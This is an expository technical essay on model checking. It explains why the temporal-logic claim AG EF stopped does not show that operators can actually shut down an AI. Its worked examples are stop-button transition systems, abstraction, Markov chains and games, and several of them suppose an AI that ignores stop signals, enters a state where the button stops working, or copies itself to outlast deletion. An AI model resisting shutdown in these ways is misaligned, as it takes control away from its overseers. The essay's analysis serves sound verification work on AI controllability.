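# Whose choices satisfy the existential path quantifier in claims that shutdown stays reachable

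## The formula that says stopping always remains possible

To verify a computer system by model checking, an engineer writes a finite model of everything the system might do, states a requirement as a formula of temporal logic (a logic with operators for what holds at some later time, or at all later times), and runs a program that decides whether the model satisfies the formula. For an AI system that people need to be able to shut down, a natural requirement is that stopping always remains possible. A common way to write this is AG EF stopped, which means that from every reachable state, some continuation leads to a state in which the system has stopped.

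The formula concerns only whether that continuation exists. Stopping may require a person to press a button, a network to carry the signal and an AI to obey it. AG EF stopped is true as long as the model always allows all of this to happen together, even if no single party could make it happen. The formula's value as a shutdown guarantee therefore depends on its exact definition.

### A system with four states

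*Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) describes one of the first working model checkers. Its models are transition systems, each with a finite set S of states, a relation R on those states, and a labelling P. A pair (s, t) belongs to R when the system can pass from s to t in one step. P gives the basic propositions that are true in each state, such as "stopped". R must be total, meaning that every state has at least one successor, so a state in which nothing further happens needs a transition back to itself. A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each consecutive pair belongs to R.

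Here is a small transition system for an AI with a stop button. The operator, the environment (everything between the button and the AI) and the AI make the moves.

| State | Move | Who decides | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | wait | operator | run |
| run | press the button | operator | sent |
| sent | deliver the signal | environment | received |
| sent | lose the signal | environment | run |
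| received | comply | AI | stopped |
| received | ignore | AI | run |
| stopped | none | nobody | stopped |

The system starts in *run*, and the proposition "stopped" is true only in the state of that name. The unreliable signal is modelled with a standard technique. Clarke and colleagues used it to verify the alternating bit protocol, which gets messages across an unreliable line. They replaced every instruction to send a message with a choice between sending the message and sending an error. The choice is nondeterministic, which means that the model permits both outcomes and does not specify which one occurs or how often.

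Unfolding the system from its start state gives the computation tree. The root is *run*, and each node's children are its possible successors, so every path through the system is a branch. The root's children are *run* and *sent*. The tree has eight nodes three steps below the root, and exactly one of them is *stopped*.

### "For some path" and "for all paths"

AG EF stopped is a formula of computation tree logic, or CTL. CTL builds its formulas by pairing a path quantifier with a temporal operator. The path quantifiers are E, "for some path", and A, "for all paths", and they range over the paths that start in the state under consideration. Two of the temporal operators matter here. F p is true of a path if p holds somewhere along it, the first state included. G p is true of a path if p holds everywhere along it. (The official grammar has "next" and "until" as its basic operators and obtains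 EF p as an abbreviation of "for some path, true until p".)

Because a quantifier always comes in front of the operator, the result is true or false of a state. Write π for a path and π(i) for the state at position i, counting from 0. Then:

- EF p holds in s if there is a path π from s, and a position i, such that p holds in π(i).
- AF p holds in s if for every path π from s there is a position i such that p holds in π(i).
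- AG p holds in s if for every path π from s and every position i, p holds in π(i).

In lecture slides, Gordon derives from the last clause that AG p holds in s exactly when p holds in every state reachable from s. Substituting EF p for p shows that AG EF p holds in s if, from every state t reachable from s, some path leads to a state where p holds. The path may be different for each t.

EF and AF are easy to confuse in English, where "the system can always be stopped" could mean either. Clarke and colleagues read EF p as "p potentially holds" and AF p as "p is inevitable", and Graf (1984), in *On Lamport's comparison between linear and branching time temporal logic*, wrote them as POT and INEV. Lamport (1980) addressed the confusion in *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* after watching people at a Stanford seminar get muddled over "always" and "eventually". "Not never stopped" and "sometimes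 stopped" mean the same thing along a single path, but over a tree the first becomes EF stopped and the second becomes AF stopped.

In the example, EF stopped is true in *run*, but AF stopped is false because some paths never stop. On one, the operator waits forever and the system stays in *run*. On another, the operator keeps pressing but the environment loses every signal. On a third, the signal always arrives but the AI always ignores it. Tripakis (2019), in *System Specification, Verification and Synthesis*, makes the same point with a system that has only two states, normal and faulty, with a fault transition from the first to the second and a recovery transition back. "It is possible to recover from any fault" is true of that system, although one of its behaviours stays in the faulty state forever.

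### Searching backwards from *stopped*

A model checker establishes EF stopped by starting from the goal and working backwards. Randour (2021), in *Formal Methods for System Design*, presents the procedure as a growing sequence of sets. T₀ contains the states in which the goal already holds. Each later set Tᵢ₊₁ contains everything in Tᵢ together with every state that has at least one successor in Tᵢ. So Tᵢ is the set of states from which the goal is at most i steps away, and because the system is finite the sequence must stop growing at some point. For the stop button it runs as follows:

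- T₀ = {stopped}
- T₁ = {stopped, received}, because *received* has a transition to *stopped*
- T₂ = {stopped, received, sent}, because *sent* has a transition to *received*
- T₃ = {stopped, received, sent, run}, because *run* has a transition to *sent*
- T₄ = T₃, and the search ends

EF stopped holds in all four states, so AG EF stopped holds in *run* and the system meets its requirement. The method is also fast, since Clarke and colleagues prove that checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the system (states plus transitions).

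This result depends on the rule requiring only "at least one" successor in the set. The state *received* enters T₁ because of its comply transition alone, even though it also has a transition to *run*, which is not in T₀. If the rule instead required all successors to be in the set, the same procedure would compute AF stopped. Then *received* would not qualify, because ignoring leads outside the set. Neither would *sent* or *run*, so the search would halt at once with {stopped}, meaning that stopping is inevitable only in the state *stopped* itself.

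So the two operators resolve every choice in the model the same way, EF always favourably to stopping and AF always unfavourably. (Logics of strategies, which name the parties whose choices count as favourable, fall between these extremes.)

AG EF stopped rules out traps, which are reachable states from which the system cannot stop even if everybody cooperates. Suppose the AI had a third option in *received*, a move to a new state *locked* in which the button no longer works and whose only transition leads back to itself. The backward search would never add *locked* to any set. EF stopped would still hold in *run*, but AG EF stopped would fail there, and a checker like that of Clarke and colleagues would try to produce a path from the start into the trap. It makes sense to demand that a model have no traps, but it is a mistake to treat their absence as an ability to stop the system.

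### A property about resets

The pattern AG EF appears in teaching material as a reset property and did not start out as a statement about control. Gordon's example is AG(EF Restart), which he reads as "From any state it is possible to get to" a state where Restart holds. Tripakis's example requires a way back to the initial state from any reachable state, as does the one in Baier and Katoen's textbook, in the pages that Farzan (2020) reproduces for students in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*. A designer who asks for this wants to know that no sequence of events leaves the device stuck. None of these examples includes a party with an interest in preventing the reset, so there is little reason to ask who performs it.

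Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, explain more carefully why anyone would assert only that a path exists. They think that someone checking a finished program usually cares about what holds on all paths. Existential claims are useful in specifications, where they exclude a program that satisfies its other requirements by leaving options out. In their example, several processes each serve a computer terminal and compete for a shared resource. An idle process may or may not ever receive a character from the keyboard. A correct design has to allow both, so the specification includes one formula saying that the process can stay idle forever and another saying that it can begin requesting the resource. Without these formulas, the specification would accept a degenerate program in which every process always goes on to make a request.

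In this example, a user outside the program controls the keyboard. The EF conjunct checks that the design allows typing. It does not guarantee that a character will arrive or that the process can produce one. Read the same way, AG EF stopped means that the design always allows stopping.

### Why linear-time logic cannot state it

The main alternative to CTL is linear-time temporal logic, or LTL, whose formulas describe one path at a time. A system satisfies an LTL formula when every path from the start satisfies it. Könighofer and Pranger, in *Temporal Logic*, treat LTL as having a single "for all paths" at the front, which people usually omit. An E therefore cannot appear further inside the formula.

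The obvious translation, GF stopped ("at every point, stopped holds now or later"), is too strong. As Randour points out, a formula of this shape requires every path to keep returning to the goal, whereas the original required only that a return be possible. The stop-button system violates GF stopped on the path where the operator waits forever. No other translation works either, and the same example can be used to prove it.

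Call the system M, and let M′ be the same system without the comply transition, so that from *received* the AI can only ignore the signal. Every path of M′ from *run* is also a path of M. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF stopped. Since M satisfies AG EF stopped, φ would hold on all paths of M, and therefore on all paths of M′, so M′ would also satisfy AG EF stopped. But no path of M′ from *run* reaches *stopped*, so no such φ exists.

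This argument is a variant of one that Lamport made first. Lamport's version relied on sets of paths that no transition relation could generate, so Graf, as well as Emerson and Halpern, rebuilt it for transition systems. Graf's models are even smaller than those in the stop button example. Each has two states, one where p holds and one where it doesn't, and the models differ only in whether a transition leads from the second state to the first. Graf also observed that the proof doesn't depend on which operators the linear-time logic has, so the result still holds if more are added, as long as a formula must still hold on every path.

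The proof matters in practice because engineers routinely verify a model that allows more behaviour than the real system will show. They reason that whatever holds on all paths of the model also holds on all paths of the system. This reasoning is sound for LTL formulas but not for AG EF stopped, as M′ shows. An AI that ignores every signal stays within the behaviour M allows, but verifying the formula on M does not show whether the operator can stop that AI.

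Unlike LTL, CTL is sensitive to when a choice occurs. Baier and Katoen, in the pages that Farzan reproduces, compare two vending machines. After taking a coin, one machine picks soda or beer. The other has a button for each drink and blocks one of the buttons as it takes the coin. Both machines produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so no LTL formula over those events can distinguish them. A CTL formula can, because only the first machine has a moment after payment when both drinks are still possible. But Baier and Katoen also note that the customer has no control over which drink comes out of either machine. CTL can express that a choice is still open, but not whose choice it is.

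The same holds for the stop button. The witness path for EF stopped, the path that makes the formula true, is *run*, *sent*, *received*, *stopped*. Whatever happens earlier, every path that first reaches *stopped* does so by these three moves in a row. The operator presses the button, the environment delivers the signal and the AI complies. The "Who decides" column in the table above is a note for the reader. R contains only the pairs of states, so the backward search would have given the same answer if all three moves had belonged to the operator, or all three to the AI. To rely on AG EF stopped, an operator needs to know which moves on that path are theirs, and what must be true of the environment and the AI for the other moves to follow.

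## The different choices that one transition relation merges

A transition relation doesn't record that information. R would contain the pair (*received*, *stopped*) even if the engineer who wrote the model didn't know whether the AI could take that step. In *An introduction to probabilistic automata*, Stoelinga explains why modellers leave choices open. They may not want to fix the speeds of components that run in parallel or prescribe how the environment behaves, they may want to leave alternatives to whoever implements the specification, or they may lack facts about the system. A state with several successors can represent any of these.

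Merging the choices does no harm if the requirement must hold however they turn out, and Stoelinga gives this as the reason missing facts can be modelled as open choices. AF stopped is such a requirement, because if every path stops, it does not matter who picks the path. EF stopped requires only one path that stops, so it matters who would have to pick it.

### Five sources of branching

For a stop button it is useful to separate the AI from the operator, which gives five sources of branching.

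| Source | What settles the choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI | the AI, while it runs | comply or ignore |
| Operator | a person, while the AI runs | press or wait |
| Environment | the network, the hardware, other people | deliver or lose the signal |
| Scheduler | whatever decides which component moves next | run the stop handler now or later |
| Modeller's uncertainty | a fact that is already fixed but that the modeller doesn't know | whether the installed version has a stop handler |

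The running example has no scheduler, because only one party has a move in each state. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, call such a system turn-based synchronous. In their asynchronous version, the scheduler is a separate party that selects one of the others in every state, and the selected party determines the next state.

Now suppose that the AI consists of two processes, a worker that does the task and a handler that shuts everything down. In *received*, the worker's only step leads back to *run* and the handler's only step leads to *stopped*, so neither process has a choice. The operating system's scheduler chooses which one runs first, and if it always chooses the worker, the AI never stops. R is the same as before, but the scheduler, rather than the AI, now chooses between *run* and *stopped*.

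Uncertainty differs from the other cases because nobody makes a choice while the system runs. Stoelinga's example is a channel that loses either one bit in 100 or one in 200 on average. The modeller doesn't know which, so includes both as alternatives. Similarly, an engineer who has never seen the AI's code might give *received* both a comply transition and an ignore transition. Including both is cautious for proving a property of all paths, but incautious for proving EF stopped. The comply transition makes the formula true, and it is in the model only because the engineer could not rule it out.

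A permissive specification has the same effect. If it lets a supplier choose whether to include a stop handler, a model of the specification contains both branches and satisfies EF stopped, even though a supplier who leaves the handler out still complies.

### Internal and external choices

Some modelling languages for open systems, whose behaviour depends on their environment as well as their own state, keep part of this distinction. They separate internal nondeterminism, the choices the system makes, from external nondeterminism, the choices the environment makes. Alur and colleagues name CSP, I/O automata and Reactive Modules as examples.

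In the automata that Stoelinga describes, the names on the transitions show which component makes a choice. An empty communication channel has one transition named "send 0" and another named "send 1". The sending process decides which one occurs, because it takes part in these external actions. If two transitions from a state have the same name, or names that are invisible from outside, the automaton itself chooses between them. I/O automata must also accept every input in every state. An AI modelled as an I/O automaton therefore could not refuse to receive the stop signal, although it could ignore it afterwards.

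External choices complicate EF claims because an environment may not keep all of them open. *Module Checking Revisited* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1997) illustrates this with a machine that serves ham or cheese sandwiches on request to an endless line of hungry people. If the people in line ask for both kinds, the machine can always eventually serve ham. If none of them likes ham, the same machine can't. For properties of all paths, it is enough to check the machine against an environment that leaves every option open, since any other environment only removes behaviour. That check is not enough for a possibility property, because the removed behaviour may include the witness path.

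The same problem arises when engineers verify one component and then install it in a larger system. Alur and colleagues note that a component can satisfy an EF formula even if a system containing it does not. For example, an AI might pass the check on a test bench, where the harness can supply any signal. If the company then installs it behind a network that never forwards the stop signal, EF stopped is false in *run*.

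Which choices count as the system's and which as the environment's depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. If the system is the AI, complying is an internal choice and pressing the button is an external one, but if the system is the operator's console, pressing is internal and complying is external. The stop button also involves three parties, and this division has only two sides. Alur and colleagues allow any number of players, each with its own moves. A plain transition system is the special case with a single player, who can always choose the next state alone, so E in effect treats all the parties as one player.

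### Owners on the witness path

In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) extend the usual model, which has a set of states S and a transition relation R, with a set A of agents and a function α from R to A. The function labels each transition with the agent that causes it. The labels don't change the model checker's verdict, but when it finds a witness path, a reader can use them to see which agent causes each transition on that path.

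For the running example, α supplies the "Who decides" column that R leaves out. AG EF stopped requires a witness path from each of the four states, and the owners differ:

| State | Moves still needed | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| run | press, deliver, comply | operator, environment, AI |
| sent | deliver, comply | environment, AI |
| received | comply | AI |
| stopped | none | nobody |

The operator owns a move only at the beginning. In *received*, EF stopped is true just because the AI is able to comply.

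A party that owns a move on one witness path might still be dispensable, since another path could avoid that move. Deleting the move and checking again shows whether one does. Ågotnes and colleagues study deletions of this kind, provided that every state keeps at least one successor. Without the press transition, the system never leaves *run*. Without the deliver transition, it alternates between *run* and *sent*. Without the comply transition, it is the system M′ from the proof about linear-time logic, in which no path from *run* stops. Each deletion makes EF stopped false in *run*, so stopping needs all three parties. If the operator also had a circuit breaker that led straight from *run* to *stopped*, EF stopped would still hold without the comply transition, and the operator would own every move on the new witness path.

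A railway crossing that Alur and colleagues model has a similar structure. A train outside the gate can request entry, the gate controller can grant the request, and the train can then enter. Some path therefore leads from outside into the gate, but it depends on the controller, which may instead deny or delay the request. Once the train is inside, it can leave in a single move, which the controller also makes.

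### Stopping without a button

The witness path may include no action by the operator. For example, an AI might be able to either continue or halt itself after each task. The model has two states, *run* and *stopped*, and three transitions: from *run* to itself, from *run* to *stopped*, and from *stopped* to itself. The backward search adds *run* after one step, so AG EF stopped holds even though the model contains no button or person.

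Now consider an AI that never halts itself but depends on a power supply that may fail. This model also has the states *run* and *stopped*, with the same three transitions, and AG EF stopped holds again. The operator can do nothing except wait for a power cut. (R does not show how likely one is, and adding probabilities would still not give the operator a move.)

The two models have identical states, transitions and labels, so a model checker receives the same input for both. It would also receive that input for an AI whose operator can unplug it at any time, so no CTL formula over these models can distinguish an operator who can shut the AI down from one who can't.

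It is easier to mistake a larger model for a proof that people can stop an AI than it is with a two-state model of a power cut. Engineers used the model checker SMV to verify the memory system of a multiprocessor computer called Gigamax. They wrote the requirement that no processor ever becomes permanently blocked from a memory cell as AG (EF read ∧ EF write). Alur and colleagues point out that this formula asserts only that all the processors can always cooperate to give one of them access, which they call "collaborative possibility". The informal requirement was about the access a processor can get whatever the others do.

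For shutdown, faults are a likely way for this to go wrong. A model that covers hardware failures may well allow a crash in every state, and a crashed AI has stopped. If we delete the comply transition from the four-state example, so that the button is useless, and add a power failure from each state to *stopped*, then AG EF stopped is true. It remains true even if the AI can also move to *locked*, the state in which the button no longer works, because a power failure leads out of that state too. The formula could detect traps in the original model, but it cannot fail when every state has a transition to *stopped*.

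Ownership labels expose the problem, but one label per transition is sometimes not enough. In a model where the AI may halt itself and the power may also fail, both events take the system from *run* to *stopped*. R contains that pair only once, so α can assign it to only one owner. *Reasoning about Choice*, by van der Hoek, Troquard and Wooldridge, avoids this by giving each agent its own transition relation and treating a choice as an agent ruling out some of its own transitions. If the AI rules out halting, the pair disappears from the AI's relation but stays in the environment's, which is correct because the AI's decision does not prevent a power cut. Deleting the pair from a single merged R would remove both the AI's halting and the power cut.

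### Steps that the real system may lack

Labeling a step with its owner helps little if the step does not exist in the real program. Real programs have far too many states to check one by one, so engineers group them. Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification* describes predicate abstraction, in which the engineer picks a list of conditions such as "x is greater than 5". All program states that agree on every condition become one abstract state. The abstract model has a transition from one abstract state to another if at least one program state in the first has a transition to a program state in the second.

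Every path of the program then has a counterpart in the abstract model, but the model may have extra paths, because one abstract step may arrive at one program state in a group and the next step may start from a different state in that group. As with M and M′, a property that holds on all paths of the model also holds on all paths of the program, but an EF formula may be true of the model only because of a path that the program cannot follow.

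A negative result for EF can be trusted, though. If no path in the model reaches the goal, even with the extra paths, then no path in the program does either. *Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) uses this to prove that a variable z never exceeds 1. An overestimate of the set of states satisfying EF (z > 1) contains no initial state, so AG (z ≤ 1) holds.

Switching to a model with too few paths makes a positive result reliable for EF *stopped* alone, but not for AG EF *stopped*. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) mentions the common case of bounded model checking, which considers paths only up to some finite length. Any path to *stopped* that such a search finds is real. But AG EF *stopped* requires such a path from every reachable state, and a model with too few paths may omit some of those states. For example, a search limited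 to ten steps would miss a trap that the system enters on the eleventh.

Ågotnes and colleagues state the general rule that, when negation applies only to basic propositions, formulas that use only E remain true after transitions are added, and formulas that use only A remain true after transitions are removed. AG EF stopped uses both quantifiers, so it has neither guarantee. An extra comply transition or a missing transition to *locked* can make it true when it should be false. Checking it on an approximate model therefore requires two estimates of R, one too large and one too small.

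### May and must transitions

The standard remedy is to put both estimates into one model. Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan (2001), in *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems*, want to check properties such as "for every input, some execution lets the user restart the service", which has much the same shape as AG EF stopped. They use models with two transition relations:

- There is a may-transition from a to b if some program state in group a has a transition to some state in group b.
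- There is a must-transition from a to b if every program state in group a has a transition to some state in group b.

Every must-transition is also a may-transition, and formulas can now be true, false or unknown. Under the CTL rules in *Abstract Model Repair* (2015), "some next state satisfies p" is true if a must-transition leads to a state where p is true, false if every may-transition leads to a state where p is false, and unknown otherwise. Applied step by step, this rule makes EF stopped true if a path of must-transitions reaches *stopped*, false if no path of may-transitions does, and unknown otherwise.

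Suppose an AI reads its stop signal only between tasks, and one of its tasks never ends. The program has three states. It starts in *idle*, from which it can move to *busy* or *stopped*, and it can never leave either of those. AG EF stopped is false because the program can reach *busy*, and it cannot reach *stopped* from there.

An engineer who looks only at whether the AI has stopped will group *idle* and *busy* into one state, *on*, and obtain a model with two states:

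| Abstract step | May | Must | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| on to on | yes | yes | *idle* and *busy* can both move to *busy* |
| on to stopped | yes | no | *idle* can stop, *busy* cannot |
| stopped to stopped | yes | yes | the only step available |

With the may-transitions alone, this is an ordinary over-approximate model. A model checker adds *on* to the backward search because of the step from *on* to *stopped*, and wrongly reports that AG EF stopped is true. With both relations, the engineer runs the backward search twice. The search along must-transitions finds only *stopped*, so it does not establish EF stopped in *on*. The search along may-transitions finds both states, so it does not refute EF stopped in *on* either. The verdicts for EF stopped in *on* and for AG EF stopped are therefore both unknown.

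The engineer can then separate *idle* from *busy* and check again, which gives the correct answer, false. If the programmers fix the fault so that *busy* can also move to *stopped*, the step from *on* to *stopped* becomes a must-transition, and AG EF stopped is now true of both the two-state model and the program. Godefroid shows that a true or false verdict also holds for every system that fills in the missing details, and that three-valued checking takes no more computation, in order of magnitude, than ordinary checking.

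Before the fix, the right answer for the two-state model is "unknown". *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) describes refinement, or filling in details, as removing may-transitions or turning them into must-transitions. Removing the step from *on* to *stopped* gives an AI that never stops, while turning it into a must-transition gives an AI that can always stop. Both are consistent with what the engineer knows.

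Must-transitions are a demanding standard, and an unknown verdict sometimes results only from a poor choice of groups. Godefroid and colleagues give the example of a program that runs x = z, with groups that record whether x is odd, whether y is positive and whether z is negative. Whether x ends up odd depends on whether z is odd, which the groups don't record. The group where all three conditions hold therefore has may-transitions to two groups, but a must-transition only to the two taken together.

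The word "must" can also mislead. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) describes must-transitions as steps that "will necessarily take place". This cannot be literally true of a state with two must-transitions, such as *on* after the fix, because the system takes only one step at a time. A must-transition guarantees only that the step is available. The repaired AI may still stay in *on* forever, and the step to *stopped* is a must-transition whether it belongs to the AI, the operator or the power supply.

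## Lucky environment moves and what probabilities add

An available step may also be very unlikely. In the four-state example, R does not show how often the line delivers a signal. PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems, also accepts ordinary CTL formulas. According to its manual page *Non-probabilistic Properties*, an engineer who checks whether some path reaches a goal gets a witness path if one does. This path comes without a probability.

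A Markov chain replaces the transition relation R with a function P that gives each pair of states (s, t) the probability of moving from s to t. The probabilities out of each state sum to 1. The pairs with a probability above 0 form an ordinary transition relation, so CTL formulas still apply. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, proves that EF p holds in a state exactly when the probability of reaching p from there is above 0. If EF p holds, some finite path leads to p, and its probability is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. Conversely, if the probability of reaching p is positive, at least one path must reach p.

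That probability can be arbitrarily small. Suppose a signal arrives one time in a million and a lost signal permanently burns out the button. EF stopped is still true in *run*, but AG EF stopped is false because the system can't reach stopped once the button has burnt out.

### Moves that have no probability

To turn the whole example into a Markov chain, an engineer would need a probability for every choice, including the operator's and the AI's. PRISM's *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011), a set of lecture slides, advises against assigning probabilities to much the same choices that Stoelinga leaves open, including those of an unknown adversary in a security protocol. An AI that might have a motive to ignore the button seems to belong in the same category as that adversary. In the stop-button example, that leaves only the line to be given a probability, provided someone has measured how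 often it fails.

A Markov decision process includes both decisions and chance. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Once every party has a strategy, only chance remains, and the result is a Markov chain. In the example, the operator can wait or press in *run*, and the AI can comply or ignore in *received*. No one makes a decision in *sent*, where the line delivers the signal with probability 0.9 and loses it with probability 0.1. The probability of ever reaching *stopped* from *run* depends on the strategies.

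| Operator | AI | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| always presses | always complies | 1 |
| always presses | ignores one signal, then complies | 1 |
| presses once, then waits | always complies | 0.9 |
| always presses | always ignores | 0 |
| always waits | any strategy | 0 |

The maximum probability of reaching *stopped* is 1 and the minimum is 0. EF stopped means only that the maximum is above 0, and implies nothing about the minimum. If a path to *stopped* exists, strategies that choose the actions along it will follow it with positive probability, and if no path exists, the probability is 0 under all strategies. The maximum is taken over the operator's and the AI's strategies together, so it treats them as one player, as E does.

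### Why a finite Markov chain stops

AG EF stopped is a much stronger requirement. If it holds in a finite Markov chain, the chain reaches *stopped* with probability 1.

To see why, suppose the chain has N states. From every reachable state, a shortest path leads to *stopped*, and it has fewer than N steps because it never repeats a state. There are finitely many of these paths and each has a positive probability, so let α be the smallest of those probabilities. Wherever the chain is now, its chance of stopping within the next N steps is at least α. The chance that it is still running is therefore at most 1 − α after N steps and at most (1 − α)^k after kN steps, which tends to 0 as k grows.

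Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr state this more generally in *Decisive Markov Chains* (2007). They call a chain decisive for a target if, with probability 1, it reaches either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. Every finite chain is decisive, and AG EF stopped rules out the second outcome, so a finite chain that satisfies it stops with probability 1. Katoen also gives the converse for a target that the chain never leaves, such as *stopped*. If the chain can enter a state from which the target is unreachable, it does so with positive probability, and its chance of stopping is below 1. In a finite chain, AG EF stopped is therefore equivalent to stopping with probability 1, and whether the chain does so depends only on which transitions have positive probability.

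The formula's truth doesn't depend on the exact loss rate, which helps when nobody knows that rate but also makes the formula a crude measure of risk. Suppose the AI always complies and the operator always presses, but each press has a one-in-a-billion chance of jamming the button for good. AG EF stopped is then false, even though the chain stops with probability above 0.999999998, which most operators would accept.

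In a finite decision process, AG EF stopped guarantees reaching *stopped* with probability 1 only if the parties who make the decisions cooperate. They can do this by choosing, in each state, an action that has some chance of moving one step closer to *stopped*. The result is a finite Markov chain in which *stopped* remains reachable from every state, so the argument above applies. But in *received* that action is to comply, and the AI decides whether to take it. If the AI always ignores the signal, the result is a version of M′, the system without the comply transition, and it never stops.

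### A relay in place of the AI's choice

An engineer can take the decision away from the AI by wiring the line to a relay that cuts the power whenever a signal arrives. The only transition from *received* then leads to *stopped*. If the operator keeps pressing, and each signal arrives with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the model is a finite Markov chain that satisfies AG EF stopped, so it reaches *stopped* with probability 1.

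Shutdown also usually takes few presses. The AI is still running after n presses only if the line has lost all n signals, which has probability 0.1^n. That is one in a thousand after three presses and one in a million after six. The mean number of presses, m, satisfies m = 1 + 0.1m, because the operator always needs one press and, with probability 0.1, is then back in *run* and needs m more on average. This gives m = 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

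AF stopped is still false, because the model still contains the path on which the line loses every signal. Lecture slides from Sapienza University of Rome describe a protocol with the same loss rate that resends a message until it gets through, and note that the run without any delivery has probability 0. Reaching a state on every path is called sure reaching, and reaching it with probability 1 is called almost-sure reaching. *Qualitative Analysis of VASS-Induced MDPs* (2015) notes that sure reaching can be treated as a two-player game because it ignores probabilities. The relay version reaches *stopped* almost surely but not surely.

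Whether almost-sure reaching is enough depends on what the open choice in *sent* stands for. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2020), in *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains*, distinguish stochastic environments from adversarial ones. In a stochastic environment, a robot that fails to lift a block can simply try again, since it should expect only a finite amount of bad luck. In an adversarial one, its plan has to work however the choices turn out. Pressing repeatedly is a good plan against a noisy line and a worthless one against somebody who is jamming it. (Assuming a stochastic environment is close to a fairness assumption, and van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, find probabilistic fairness basically identical to one standard form, strong fairness of transitions.)

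### When one lost signal predicts the next

The figure 0.1^n assumes that losses are independent. Suppose instead that the line delivers everything when it is up and loses everything when it is down. It is down at the first press with probability 0.1. If it is down at any press, it recovers before the next one with probability 0.01. The first press works nine times in ten, as before, but the chance that the system is still running after n presses is now 0.1 × 0.99^(n−1). If the line can never recover, the chance stays at 0.1.

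| Losses | Still running after 1 press | After 3 presses | After 10 presses | Mean number of presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | 1.11 |
| long outages | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.091 | 11 |
| permanent outage | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite |

The system still stops with probability 1 when outages are long, but only with probability 0.9 when an outage is permanent. A correct model of the permanent outage has separate states for a working line and a dead one, and AG EF stopped is false in that model. An engineer who measures the 0.9 on first presses and assigns it to the single state *sent* will get the first row of the table for all three lines.

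The same mistake is possible with the AI itself. Suppose that engineers test 100 copies of an AI once each, and 99 of them comply. The results are just as compatible with 99 copies that always comply and one that never does as with every copy having a 0.99 chance of complying at each press. Replacing the AI's choice with a probability of 0.99 assumes the latter, and implies that two presses both fail only once in 10,000 times. But if one copy never complies, pressing again has no effect on it. The calculation needs the chance that a particular copy complies after it has already ignored a signal, while the test measured the rate across copies. There is little reason to expect the two to be equal, since whatever made the copy ignore the first signal will often still be present at the second.

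The calculation doesn't require full independence, though. If every press has at least some fixed chance α of working, whatever happened before it, the chance of still running after n presses is at most (1 − α)^n. This bound holds even if an opponent decides how noisy the line is, as long as they cannot push any press's chance of working below α.

An opponent who can drop every signal can prevent shutdown from being reached. *The Stochastic Arrival Problem* (2022) gives a backward search for games in which Player 1 wants to reach a target, Player 2 wants to prevent it, and chance makes some of the moves. The search starts with a set containing the target and adds states to it. A state where Player 1 or chance moves is added if at least one of its successors is in the set (the rule for EF), and a state where Player 2 moves is added if all of its successors are (the rule for AF). Player 1 can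 secure a positive probability of reaching the target from exactly the states in the final set.

In the relay version with a noisy line, the search adds *received*, *sent* and *run* in turn, as the search for EF stopped did. If an opponent controls the line, the search still adds *received*, because the relay leaves only one way out of it. The search does not add *sent*, because the opponent can send the system back to *run*. Without *sent*, *run* has no successor in the set, so the search does not add it either. The search ends with {stopped, received}, and from *run* the opponent can keep the probability of stopping at 0. The search for EF stopped is the special case in which the opponent has no moves.

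### A walk that can always return

The proof for finite chains used a smallest probability α, and an infinite model may not have one. One example is a model of an AI that can copy itself while an automatic process tries to delete the copies. State n means that n copies are running, and state 0 is *stopped*. At each step the number of copies goes up by one with probability 2/3 and down by one with probability 1/3. From any n, n deletions in a row lead to state 0, so AG EF stopped holds.

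Let h be the probability of ever reaching 0 from one copy. With probability 1/3, the first step reaches 0. With probability 2/3, there are now two copies, and the chain has to come down two levels, each with probability h. So h = 1/3 + (2/3)h², which has the solutions 1/2 and 1. The correct solution is 1/2, because the chance of reaching 0 within k steps never exceeds 1/2. That chance is 0 for k = 0, and if it is at most 1/2 for some k, then it is at most 1/3 + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/2 for k + 1. From n copies, the chain has to come down n levels, so its chance of ever reaching 0 is (1/2)^n. With ten copies running, that is about one in a thousand.

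This is the "gambler's ruin" walk, which Abdulla and colleagues use as their counterexample. If the walk moves away from 0 with probability x, its chance of reaching 0 from 1 is (1 − x)/x when x is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Katoen uses the same walk to prove that no CTL formula expresses "reaches the target with probability 1" for all Markov chains. The walks with x = 1/4 and x = 3/4 have the same transitions, so they satisfy the same CTL formulas, but only the walk with x = 1/4 reaches 0 with probability 1.

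The failure can also keep an algorithm from stopping. Abdulla and colleagues describe one that explores paths in order of length and keeps two totals: the probability of having reached the target and the probability of having entered a state from which the target can't be reached. The algorithm stops when the two totals add up to at least 1 minus a chosen error. For the relay with an error of 0.01, it stops after counting the second press. For the walk with x = 2/3 and any error below 1/2, it runs forever because the first total never exceeds 1/2 and the second stays at 0.

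*Decisive Markov Chains* shows that an infinite chain is safe if, for some fixed α > 0, every state from which the target is reachable has at least a chance α of reaching it. A chain is also safe if, from every state, it reaches the same finite set of states with probability 1. Channels that can hold any number of messages satisfy this second condition if each message in transit has the same independent chance of disappearing at every step. Roughly, a fuller channel loses more messages, so it keeps emptying. In some older models, which allow at most one loss per step or losses only during sending, a loss probability above 0.5 is enough to satisfy the second condition.

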